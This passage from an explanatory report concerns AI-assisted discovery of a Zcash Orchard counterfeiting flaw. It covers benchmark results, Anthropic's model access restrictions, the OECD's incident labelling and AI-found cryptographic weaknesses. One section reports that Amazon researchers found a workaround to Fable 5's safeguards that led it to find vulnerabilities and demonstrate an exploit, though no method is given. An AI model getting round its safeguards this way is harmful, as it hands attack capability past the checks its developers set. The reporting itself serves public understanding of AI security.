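| The model tries to argue that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| AI helps a tool that analyses the program's possible paths | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| AI helps a tool that tries many unusual inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Knowing the rule made a very large difference. Zcash publishes its rules in detail, including the one that Orchard's circuit failed to enforce, so a search of Orchard is closer to the right-hand column for attackers and defenders alike. None of the 21 bugs was in a zero-knowledge circuit, so the percentages may not apply to Orchard.

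Newer models did much better at reviewing code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2, released about a year later, found 15. This supports the view that a new model may have helped Hornby, but it doesn't show whether he needed one. In a separate round, the researchers also found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of Linux.

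The best model in the test scored 15 out of 21, missing six bugs that people already knew about, so a clean AI review should not fully reassure anyone.

### Who can use the strongest models

If stronger models find more flaws, it matters who gets the models first. Bloomberg's June article on Zcash mentioned that Anthropic had shut down access to its most advanced models after a US order about foreign nationals. That was true when Bloomberg wrote it, but the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and never covered Opus 4.8.

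Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected security partners. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Padmanabhan's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available.

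Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced version. Anthropic replies that it only led Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. In the company's tests, older models, including Opus 4.8, identified the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration.

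Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere and took away defenders' best tool. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security industry.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit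 its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Anthropic still offers two versions. On 9 November it made Fable 5.2 generally available and offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it.

Fable 5's filters deliberately block many requests that might be defensive, such as a search for vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An ordinary user who asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in a circuit could therefore have been passed to Opus 4.8, the model used to find the Orchard flaw. Restricting the strongest models may give defenders a head start on the hardest flaws, but it would not have stopped attackers from finding this one.

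### Is a successful rescue an "AI incident"?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm involving AI. The monitor lists the Zcash case twice as an "AI incident", with two different explanations. AI wrote both, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view.

OECD's *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Market Turmoil* calls the case an incident mainly because AI helped find the flaw and prevent harm. This is a strange reason, since it would also make every useful medical scan an incident.

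OECD's *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Crypto Market Crash* gives a better reason by counting the fall in price as the harm. People who sold at the bottom did lose money because of a discovery made with AI, but the coin was already defective. If a surveyor finds a cracked beam and the house loses half its value, the problem is still the crack. Without Hornby's report, holders would have kept their wealth on paper but remained exposed to the risk of unlimited counterfeiting.

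Because of the label, anyone who uses the monitor's entries to measure AI's dangers would count this case twice and group it with thefts. A separate category for flaws that defenders find with AI would keep the market losses on record without treating the search itself as the accident.

### When the mathematics is at fault

The AI discoveries described so far in this section all concern mistakes in software. Orchard's flaw was in the implementation, as Blockhead (2026) noted, so correcting the code was enough. A weakness in the mathematics is worse because it exposes everyone who relies on the same method at once. The code may do exactly what its designers intended, which leaves nothing to correct, so the only remedy is to move to different cryptography.

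AI has also begun to find weaknesses of this kind. On 28 July, the day Ironwood opened, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two improved attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

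The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. The world is already replacing its older public-key cryptography, so AI can test the new methods before everyone depends on them.

Zcash has its own old pool to replace, Sapling. *Sapling withdraw-only discussion kickoff*, a forum proposal of April 2026, would stop deposits into it a year after a vote, probably in June 2027. The reason at the time was that quantum computers might break the cryptography. Developers were preparing a way for owners of Orchard coins to recover them if that happened, but did not plan one for Sapling. Sapling still held about 600,000 ZEC, down from 1.1 million at the start of 2024, and mining pools accounted for most of its activity.

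Supporters of closing the old pools disagreed about the deadline. Some wanted to wait until wallets and exchanges were ready, because inattentive users might otherwise be stranded. A supporter who had worked in large organisations replied that such organisations change nothing without a fixed date. One supporter argued that the closure would leave attackers less code to exploit.

The proposal recommended that users move to Orchard. Nobody in the discussion knew that Orchard had a counterfeiting flaw, and anyone who followed the advice in April moved from a pool with no known flaw to one that a forger could have drained. Leaving old cryptography is sensible in the long run, but people have had less time to find the mistakes in newer code.

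A November call to leave Sapling was based on a different concern, that AI-driven mathematics might weaken the pool's cryptography. Sapling's proofs depend on pairings, an operation on certain elliptic curves. Orchard and Ironwood do not use pairings, so a mathematical advance against them could break Sapling's proofs and leave the newer pools intact. An advance against elliptic curves in general would threaten all three pools.

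The worry looked more realistic after 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", according to the joint statement. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods.

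They did not name the affected algorithms or mention Zcash, so the statement is not evidence that Sapling is broken. They said the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Zcash's shielded pools don't use those standards for their proofs, so this assurance doesn't extend to their users. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

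If Sapling's mathematics did fail, the turnstile would cap the losses, but owners would again have to withdraw their coins before a forger withdrew counterfeit ones. Ironwood's design allows for a recovery system that, once Zcash's developers have built it, should help against an attack based on a new theorem as well as one using a quantum computer.
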